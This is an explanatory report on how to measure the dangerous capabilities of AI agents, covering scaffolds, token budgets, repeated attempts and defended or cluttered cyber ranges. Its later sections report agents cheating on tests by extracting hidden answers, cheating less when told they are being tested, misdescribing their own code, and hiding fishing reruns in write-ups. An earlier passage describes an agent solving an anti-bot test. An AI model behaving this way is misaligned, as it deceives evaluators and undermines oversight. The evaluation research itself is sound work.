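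A shorter test can therefore rank new entries well, but Ndzomga did not test whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models kept the same order on AI research tasks in three scaffold settings. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra did not keep the same order. Ndzomga also advises against using the shorter test for claims about absolute ability. The shorter test leaves out tasks that fewer than 30 per cent of earlier entries solved, and those may be the tasks that matter most in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

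### A procedure for choosing the set-up

An evaluator who wants to know the most a given actor could get from a model can work through the following steps.

1. Grant every tool that the actor could use. For a cyberattack this will usually include a shell, a way to write and edit files, the standard attack software and web access. Web access needs care if the answers are online. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71 per cent of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official repair from the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the web. An evaluator whose actor would have the web could block the pages with the answers, or supply offline copies of manuals.

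2. Test the set-up before testing the model. Yao and colleagues ran a reference solution to each of their 300 tasks and confirmed that it earned full marks. Sending a known solution through the whole scaffold, including the code that submits it, would also reveal a fault like the one in the minimal wrapper. It is worth adding stray spaces and line breaks to the known answer, because METR's scoring code had rejected some right answers for that reason.

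3. Try at least three scaffolds of different kinds: a plain loop, one that adds planning or checking, and the developer's own product for that model. No one kind won consistently in these studies. Starace points out that even one alternative can reveal whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold. If the three give very different results, the evaluator has good reason to try more.

4. Run each set-up at least twice. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about five points four times in five. Most dangerous-capability evaluations have far fewer tasks than that, so their scores alone will seldom identify the best scaffold. The final score should come from fresh attempts with the chosen set-up, preferably on tasks that played no part in the choice.

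5. Read the failed transcripts before rejecting a scaffold or concluding that the model lacks the ability.

The last step can change the conclusion completely. Li and colleagues describe a task in which the model Kimi K3 had to edit an image. In two scaffolds, PI and openJiuwen, it started the image editor with a command that left the program waiting for input indefinitely. PI set no time limit on commands, so the model received no further output and the attempt ended at the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported this to the model. Kimi then identified the problem, found that the editor had already saved the picture, and passed. That success was partly luck, but the failure in PI is almost no evidence of whether Kimi could do the task.

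In another case, GPT-6 Astra met a web page with a test meant to keep out automated programs. In three scaffolds, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of the scaffolds ended the attempt there. The third sent a standard message telling the model to continue, as a real attacker would have, and the model installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and finished the task.

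Several patterns in a transcript suggest that the scaffold or the wrapper failed:

| What the transcript shows | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A command never returns, and the attempt ends in silence | No time limit on commands | Stop the command and tell the model |
| The model repeats a call to a missing tool, or leaves out a required part of a call | The tools don't match what the model expects, or the error message is unclear | Offer the tool in the expected form and explain the error |
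| A reply breaks off in the middle and the attempt ends | A limit on the length of one reply | Let the model continue |
| A notice or summary replaces a result before the model has read it | The scaffold shortens the conversation too early | Keep unread results in full |
| The model asks a question and nobody answers | The scaffold expects a user | Send a standard reply |
| The work is right but the score is zero | The wrapper or the scoring code | Repair it and score the attempt again |

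These faults are common enough to affect overall results. OpenHands ends an attempt when the model repeats the same failing action, and this stopped 55 attempts in the study by Li and colleagues. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B. It ended 34 attempts because a reply reached the length limit, and all but one of those failed. Allowing longer replies seemed to recover some of the lost tasks, though the improvement could be due to chance.

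Other failures seem to come much more from the model itself. Li and colleagues read all 45 of Kimi K3's failed attempts at the difficult command-line tasks in openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the model ended with a report that it had checked every requirement. The scaffold had usually asked it to check its work again before finishing, but in the cases the researchers compared closely, the reminder never decided the outcome. In one case, the model had to design a games console whose picture matched a reference exactly. It compared two different frames, found no difference, and repeated the faulty comparison when asked to check.

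If it is unclear whether the model or the scaffold caused a failure, the evaluator can fix the suspected fault in the scaffold and rerun the task several times. A model that still fails with working tools, readable error messages and plenty of budget left probably can't do the task in that scaffold. It may still succeed in a different one, as Kimi K3 did when it built the console correctly.

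## Setting the budget of computation and attempts

The token budget a model needs depends on the task, and for long cyberattacks it is far larger than evaluators used to allow.

### Why a limit stops the longest tasks first

A model uses tokens to write commands, read their output and reason between steps, so tasks with more steps need more tokens. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 blog post from the UK AI Security Institute, compares the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Across 211 programming tasks and 78 cyber tasks, this minimum rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

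AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a minute's work takes thousands of tokens, an hour's takes millions and a week's takes billions. This rises faster than its fitted relationship, under which an hour's work should take at most 60 times as many tokens as a minute's.

Suppose a model needs 1 million tokens for a one-hour task and 5 to 10 million for a ten-hour task. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it can make a false start on the short task and still finish, but it cannot finish the long one, however capable it is.

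AISI found an extreme case in The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network without active defenders. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to stealing data from an internal database, and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions, even for models that could complete the attack with a larger budget.

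Much smaller limits can have the same effect on shorter tasks. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a model had to build simulations of electronic circuits. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, it succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts and typically ran out of tokens before it had written anything. With twice the limit, it succeeded in 32 of 62. The model also passed all four attempts when the real limit was raised but the instructions still stated the old one, so the improvement came from the extra tokens and not from what the model was told about its budget.

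Hitting the limit doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure, because the model may have been wasting tokens on tools it could not use properly.

Token use has also risen over the years for two reasons, which Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates. Models now take on larger tasks, which need more tokens, and they may also use more tokens on a task of the same size. The growth in task size alone means that a token limit chosen for last year's tasks may be too low for this year's.

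### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at AISI, is the most systematic test of token limits so far. The researchers ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 (released in May 2025) to GPT-5.4 (March 2026), on five benchmarks in mathematics, programming, medicine and expert knowledge. They added existing results from two cyber tests, with ten models on a set of 71 short hacking tasks and five on The Last Ones. The combined results cover 12 models and seven benchmarks, but no benchmark includes all 12 models.

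The scaffold was a plain ReAct loop with three additions:

- The token limit was 5 to 30 million on the main benchmarks, 50 million on the hacking tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones.
- When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part, so the attempt could continue beyond the context window.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. If it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row, the scaffold ended the attempt.

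On the main benchmarks, each model made five attempts at each task in each of two conditions. With oracle feedback, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. Without it, the scaffold reported only that the answer had been saved. The cyber tests used only the feedback condition.

The researchers then compared scores at the budget that published evaluations usually allow with scores at their own larger budget. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the top of the range. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

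| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
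| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Relative to the increase in budget, scores on TerminalBench were rising almost as fast as those on FrontierMath. The gain on TerminalBench appears small, but its budget rose by only 37 per cent. HealthBench scores responded weakly to a larger budget, rising by a third of a point when the budget was 625 times as large.

The two large gains are averages across models, and the spread between models was nearly as large as the gains, at about 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the average gain of 11.7 points is fewer than one and a half problems per model.

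AISI's blog post reports larger gains than the table because it starts from a smaller token budget. In the post, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25 per cent. The paper reports gains of 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, but McFadyen and colleagues started from the most generous published limits, which they estimated at 7.3 million and 16 million tokens respectively. Most of the improvement on these tasks comes between 1 million tokens and those higher limits, so only the blog post's figure includes it.

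Which figure is more useful depends on the evaluation's limit. The official time limits on TerminalBench run from ten minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. Public scores on most of its tasks therefore probably reflect a budget closer to 1 million tokens than 7 million, and understate what AI systems can do by more than the table suggests. METR's programming test started with a limit of 8 million tokens, and raising it barely helped Claude Code.

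Readers often can't make this check. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources on these benchmarks and found that 42 did not state a token limit.

### Answering more than once

Most tests accept one answer. Letting the models submit again raised scores on all five main benchmarks, and telling the models whether they were right raised most of those scores further. The table shows the increase from the first submission to the highest level reached, in percentage points.

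| Benchmark | Without feedback | With oracle feedback | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 |

Feedback had a statistically clear effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam and could not test their answers, so being told that an answer was incorrect gave them new information and kept them searching. They needed 12 or 13 submissions on that exam to make 90 per cent of their gain, compared with three on FrontierMath and HealthBench.

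Without feedback, 92 per cent of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and 94 per cent on FrontierMath ended because the model kept repeating itself. Raising the token limit does not help an attempt that has stopped for this reason. On TerminalBench, about a third of the attempts without feedback used up all their tokens.

The scoring behind the gains without feedback was also more generous than it looks. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Somebody who can't recognise the correct answer would not benefit from it. When they counted only one submission per attempt, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest fall was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro held up because models tended to keep a correct repair once they found it.

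Whether a dangerous-capability evaluation should include oracle feedback depends on what the actor would learn while working. An attacker trying to break into a server sees at once whether a command has given them access, so feedback in the test tells the model little that the attacker wouldn't know. A novice who asks for a laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks that a step is wrong, so a score with oracle feedback could overstate what they could get from the model.

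### One long attempt or several short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens allows one attempt of that length or ten attempts of 1 million each. Fresh attempts help when the model may start with the wrong idea and each try is short, but not when the work is long. For example, if ten people each spend two hours on their own copy of a 20-hour job, none of them will finish it.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains this using results on single tasks. Successful attempts at a given task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, measured on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success is therefore close to zero at small budgets, rises steeply around the number of tokens the task usually needs, and then levels off. If a task usually takes about 20 million tokens, 20 attempts of 1 million will almost all fail, although they use the same total number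 of tokens as a single attempt of 20 million, which might well succeed. A benchmark's average score rises smoothly only because the steep rise comes at different budgets for different tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using the whole budget with ten attempts sharing it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten became better |
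|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On the last three benchmarks, which require many steps of tool use, splitting a smaller budget across several attempts would have lowered the score. Even at the full 10 million tokens, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt.

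The large HealthBench gain is probably inflated. Another model marked the answers, and its marks differed from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where 0.38 counted as a pass. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out because they go in both directions. They do in an average, but the highest of ten marks will tend to be too high. On Humanity's Last Exam, a check found that the same marker accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so the gain there is more trustworthy.

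Whether one long run or several shorter ones works better can also depend on the model. *Infrathon* (2026) gave two models six tasks that involved making AI software run faster, and compared one long run with two or four shorter ones that used the same total time on the same chips. The long run did better in nine of the 12 comparisons, including all four on complete systems. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, but Claude did better with short runs on three. An evaluator looking for a model's best score therefore needs several attempts, each long enough to finish the task.

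### The capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's score against the computation it was allowed to use. Evaluators can draw one from a single set of long attempts by recording how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. An attempt that succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at 10 million and a success at 15 million. The score at t tokens, y(t), is the share of attempts that had succeeded by that point.

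A curve of this kind only approximates the results of separate tests at each budget. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents controlling robots, points out that the curve shows when the recorded runs succeeded, and that an agent told to work within a smaller budget may behave differently. For example, a model told it has only 1 million tokens might skip the slow checks and finish sooner.

If the curve is still rising when the evaluator stops, the final score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast it is rising with the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

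slope at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

Here y is in percentage points and log10(2) is about 0.301, the fraction of a tenfold increase that one doubling represents on a log scale. Suppose a model has solved 42 per cent of tasks by 25 million tokens and 45 per cent by the cap of 50 million. The slope is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. If the score kept rising at that rate, which the formula can't establish, it would reach about 48 per cent at 100 million tokens and 55 per cent at 500 million.

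The researchers treat a slope below 1 as a plateau, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. Few tests are large enough to measure such a small change. With 71 hacking tasks and five attempts at each, one extra success adds 0.28 points, so the curve counts as a plateau after one late success but not after two. With FrontierMath's 12 problems, one extra success adds 1.7 points and produces a slope of 5.5, so a plateau on that test means only that no further attempts succeeded in the second half of the budget.

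By this measure, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the hacking tasks, and all six were still improving at 10 million on TerminalBench. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Three of the five models on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had stopped improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck early in the attack, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest of the five, probably stopped because it had already completed most of it.

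A flat curve also applies only to the set-up tested. It may be flat because the model stopped using its tokens, or because the scaffold failed to keep a record of what the model had done. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound because they used one simple scaffold and no methods tailored to a benchmark.

Some evaluators raise the limit until the score levels off and report only that score rather than the whole curve. METR (2026) notes that this number is not well defined if the score never levels off. As an alternative, METR describes fixing a target score and reporting the least spending that reaches it. This suits questions about what an attack would cost, but it gives no finite answer for a model that never reaches the target.

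### Hacking tasks and time horizons

The strongest evidence that ordinary limits hide dangerous abilities comes from cyber tests. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private tests with much larger token budgets. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and some needed as many as 50 million. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

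Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. AISI illustrates the possible effect with a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. Going from the smaller budget to the larger takes 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points. A developer whose safety policy requires safeguards above a 20 per cent success rate would decide they were needed if it used the second score, but not if it used the first.

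Larger budgets also raise estimates of time horizons, which AISI measures at a success rate of 80 per cent. The best models in mid-2026 had a time horizon of about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and AISI estimated it at 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. For one recent model, the same increase in the limit raised the time horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an earlier post about the same tasks, the longest task would take an expert 12 hours and only six would take eight hours or more. Unless AISI had since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation, longer than any task in the test. AISI had also timed people on just over a third of the tasks, and the other task lengths are experts' estimates.

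The set was running out of difficult tasks in any case. Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Some models can therefore finish a task that takes a person eight hours on a token budget too small for others to finish much shorter tasks, so human time is only a rough guide to how many tokens to allow.

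AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens knowing that it understates what models can do. The limit makes results comparable over the years, and without it the best models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The limit is reasonable for tracking progress, but not for arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

Even the measured rate of progress depends on the token budget. For models released over the year before AISI's analysis, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If the trend were 60 per cent steeper, they would double every 2.9 months, but this figure is only illustrative because AISI fitted the two estimates to models from different periods.

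### Why newer models gain more

Extra tokens help only if the model can use them well. AISI describes older models as losing track of what they had done, failing to recover from mistakes and planning poorly over long tasks. Such a model may use its next 10 million tokens repeating a failed attack. A newer model is more likely to recognise that the attack isn't working, return to an earlier finding and try another approach, so its performance keeps improving for longer as the token budget grows.

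To break down the improvement between generations, McFadyen and colleagues asked whether newer models solved tasks that older ones could not, solved the same tasks more consistently, or solved them with fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, were more consistent on all but HealthBench, and used significantly fewer output tokens on four. A small budget hides most of the progress on newly solvable tasks, because those tasks tend to be harder.

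The pattern is not universal. On the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in budget, once models had begun to solve tasks at all. On the other three benchmarks, the relationship with release date was weak or absent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also reports no consistent trend over time in the gain per token, though the largest useful budget has grown. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test.

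Newer models may still use larger budgets better on long cyberattacks. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into it in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 completed runs.

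The kind of task matters as much as the model's age. In hacking, programming and much of mathematics, a model can test its work as it goes, for example by checking whether an exploit opens the server or a program passes its tests, and use the result to decide whether to continue. It can't check a medical answer on HealthBench this way, so a model that keeps revising has only its own opinion to go on and may replace a good answer with a worse one. This fits AISI's results fairly well, but Humanity's Last Exam is a partial exception. Its questions allowed no tools, yet scores without feedback still rose by 8.3 points between the usual and expanded budgets. Some of that increase may come from giving credit when any one of several different answers was correct.

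### Choosing and using a budget

A high limit has no effect if the model stops before reaching it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents working on research projects each finished after spending less than half of their budget for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. Testers on another benchmark, PostTrainBench, dealt with this by telling GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. If most attempts end early, the capability curve flattens because the model stops, and a higher limit is unlikely to change that.

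Many models also let the user set how much they reason before each action, and the effect of this effort setting varies widely. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models on 161 general tasks and counted a task as passed only if the model succeeded in all three attempts. Raising the setting from low to high added 23.6 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, nearly all of it between medium and high. GPT-5.4's scores varied by no more than 3.7 points across settings and were slightly higher at medium than at high. On the robot tasks in *OpenRUA*, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 62.5 per cent at medium effort to 69.0 per cent at high. When estimating a model's best performance, it is worth trying at least the top two settings.

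Money limits computation and attempts, but less than one might expect. At 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average, and none cost as much as $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,550 per model. That is small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, though testing several scaffolds and effort settings multiplies it.

Evaluators who need to economise could start with short runs. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. But new models also solved new tasks that were hard to predict, and those are the tasks that evaluators of dangerous capabilities most need to find. Short runs are therefore better for deciding where to spend a large budget than for replacing it.

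Irregular proposes choosing the limit by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At very low limits this cost is high because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, but eventually climbs again because attempts with no hope of succeeding run for longer. AISI suggests looking for the limit at which cost per success is lowest.

That is a good way to estimate what an attack would cost, but it can understate what a model can do. Suppose attempts on one task cost $1 at 5 million tokens, $4 at 20 million and $10 at 50 million, and succeed 4, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. The cost per success is then $25, $20 and $33. An evaluator who stopped at 20 million tokens, where the cost per success is lowest, would report a success rate of 20 per cent. An attacker who expected only one chance before the victim noticed would pay the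 extra $6 to raise the chance of success to 30 per cent.

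## Checking whether the test is easier than real use

A real attacker may get only one chance before the victim notices. In most cyber evaluations, nobody guards the test network, and it contains little besides the targets. The goal is clearly stated, and someone has already confirmed that it can be reached. Each of these conditions tends to raise the score above what the model would achieve in real use, as do leaked answers and cheating that the scorer misses. Poor prompts and tight budgets have the opposite effect.

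### Adding a defender

A cyber range is a practice network for rehearsing attacks and defences. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first let AI agents attack several undefended ranges. The agents succeeded at 41 to 100 per cent of what they attempted, depending on the range. According to their summary, the attacker's success fell to between 0 and 55 per cent when the researchers added a second AI agent to defend some of the same ranges.

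The table shows how much the attacker took in each case, counted in secret strings on the first two networks and in computers on the others. The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in every case.

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending the whole network | A weaker defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 (one computer guarded) |
| 30 computers | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 (one computer guarded) |
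| A company | 11 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 (smaller model defending) |
| A healthcare provider and a government agency | 16, some of them outside the original 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 (smaller model defending) |

The 55 per cent figure comes from the company network, where the attacker took over six computers instead of 11. The summary range leaves out the weaker defences, some of which made no difference.

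Some of the successful defences are also less impressive than they look. On the 30-computer network, the defending agents stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable. That would have shut out the staff as well, and few companies could defend themselves that way for long. On the company network, the attacker had also taken only six computers in an earlier session without a defender, when some workstations crashed, so the delay is better evidence that the defence had an effect. The attack took 12 hours with Opus 4.6 defending and about four without, though the attacker still ended up in control of the network.

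The attacks compared in the last row ran for different lengths of time. The undefended attack took about 48 hours over several sessions, while the two defended ones ended after seven and five hours, when the attacker had stopped making progress. The smaller defending model mostly guarded the wrong places, and the zero in its run seems to be due mostly to strong passwords and other protections already on the network.

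A competent defender probably makes a large difference, but there were too few runs to tell how large. The difference also depends on the victim. The defending agents had a full map of the network and the administrators' passwords, and on the last two networks in the table they also had a 30-minute head start. A bank with a security team may have comparable advantages. A dental practice where nobody reads the security alerts is much closer to the undefended test, so the undefended score may be about right for victims like that.

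### Adding clutter

Psychologists have tested people in waiting rooms and at home to find out whether a busier setting lowers their scores. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is an experiment on network size by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *RangeFactory*. They used software agents to build 287 attack routes, each leading through three vulnerable computers in turn, and placed every route in four networks, ranging from about seven visible machines to about 50. The extra machines had no part in the attack. Four models each made one attempt on every network, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns.

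| Model | Success, smallest network | Success, largest network | Increase in median tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 50.2% | 70% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 36.0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 30.6% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 19.2% | 51% |

Every model lost about ten points, which was a third of Luna's successes but only about a sixth of Kimi's. This study has a stronger design than the smartphone study of older adults, because its researchers chose the surroundings and kept the task the same.

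The time limit may explain part of the loss. On the largest network, the median attempt by GLM and DeepSeek lasted an hour or slightly more, so at least half of their attempts reached the limit. Some of those might have succeeded with more time. But Luna's median attempt lasted only 35 minutes and it lost nearly as many points, so the limit probably doesn't explain all of the loss.

Fifty machines is still a small network, and the results don't show what happens with thousands. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test on a university network of 8,000 computers, in which a system of several AI agents outperformed nine of ten human testers. Size alone evidently doesn't stop an agent, though it may make the attack slower and more expensive.

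The networks in *RangeFactory* were also easier than real ones because every one had a known solution. Jiang and colleagues built 1,840 candidate networks and kept the 1,148 on which an agent with detailed guidance could complete the attack. This is good practice, since we learn nothing about a model from an impossible task, but a real attacker can't be sure that a solution exists. Kimi's overall success rate was 55.7 per cent, and it would have been about 35 per cent if the researchers had kept the discarded networks and Kimi had failed on all of them.

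### Stating the goal precisely

The information given to the model at the start mattered much more than the clutter. Jiang and colleagues tested each model with three versions of the instructions. The shortest contained the objective and the address of the entry point. The second added a map of the network. The third also listed the services to attack, their known vulnerabilities and any passwords required.

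| Model | Address and objective | With a map | With targets and vulnerabilities named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

None of the versions explained how to carry out the attack, but the fullest instructions still raised Kimi's score by 40 points, about four times as much as the largest network lowered it. Some of that gain may come from memory, because the vulnerabilities were public and probably appeared in the models' training data.

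The right version of the instructions for an evaluation depends on the actor. An experienced team might find out most of what the fullest version contains before starting, so that version is a reasonable choice for estimating what the team could do. The shortest version is closer to the situation of a novice who knows only a company's web address.

Tests can also stop too early. With the fullest instructions, Kimi got into the first computer in 73.8 per cent of attempts but completed the whole route in 55.7 per cent. Across the four models, between a quarter and nearly half of the attempts that got past the first computer failed later. Many hacking benchmarks consist of single break-ins, so their scores are weak evidence of whether a model can keep going afterwards.

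### Leaked answers and cheating

In the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a team of agents captured 19 of the 27 secret strings on one range. The agents had found solutions published online, and the researchers could confirm only 14 of the captures as genuine. The published solutions had raised the apparent score from 52 to 70 per cent.

A test can let the model look things up and still be realistic. Attackers read public descriptions of weaknesses in common software, so a model that does the same is behaving as it would in real use. But nobody has published a step-by-step solution for breaking into a particular company's network, so testers should block pages that give step-by-step solutions to the test.

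Cheating is harder to handle because the evaluator has to notice it first. METR (2026) defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

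eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. An evaluator who missed the cheating would have got that figure without knowing that it counted cheating as success.

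However, the lower figure could be too low, because it counts attempts that used a shortcut as failures. The model might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had not been there. The best remedy is to fix the flaw that allowed the shortcut and run the task again.

Models also differ widely in how often they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a December test by the AI safety company Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios five times each. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. If a benchmark has exploitable faults, comparing two such models on it may mostly measure how readily they exploit those faults.

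Telling a model about the test can change how much it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post its author calls very tentative, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The line said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a single task, but it gives evaluators reason to be careful with low cheating rates when the test is obvious.

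peralice also came close to missing some of the cheating altogether. Software had flagged several of Fable 5.2's attempts, and the model's own descriptions of its work made those flags look like mistakes. The code turned out to use different numbers from the ones the model had described. Anyone auditing a high score therefore needs to read what the model did as well as its account of it.

### Work that software can't mark

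Evaluators like tasks with answers that software can check, because they can run thousands of them cheaply. Much real work has no such answer. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether AI agents could work without one by giving them research projects.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, without internet access, to invent a new way of fine-tuning models. Epoch AI judged their methods against one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

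On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and counted only what the task allowed, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Although the project had a checkable numerical score, people still had to read the work to find out how much of the improvement was real.

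Newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, and Owen and Bye attribute this mostly to memory. But none of the models fully matched the human result, so knowing the method was apparently not enough to carry it out well.

The other experiment, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had no numerical target. The researchers gave each of two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question of a different unpublished paper. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further money for computing and full access to the web. People who had written the original papers then marked the results as they would for a leading conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1.

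The agents did the practical work well. They ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem they met except a fault in the scaffold. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' judgement was worse. One agent planned to explore different approaches for at least 36 hours but settled on one after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats but kept the flawed design. The reviewers had found many of the same faults as the human experts, but listed them among so many minor ones that the agents gave them no special weight.

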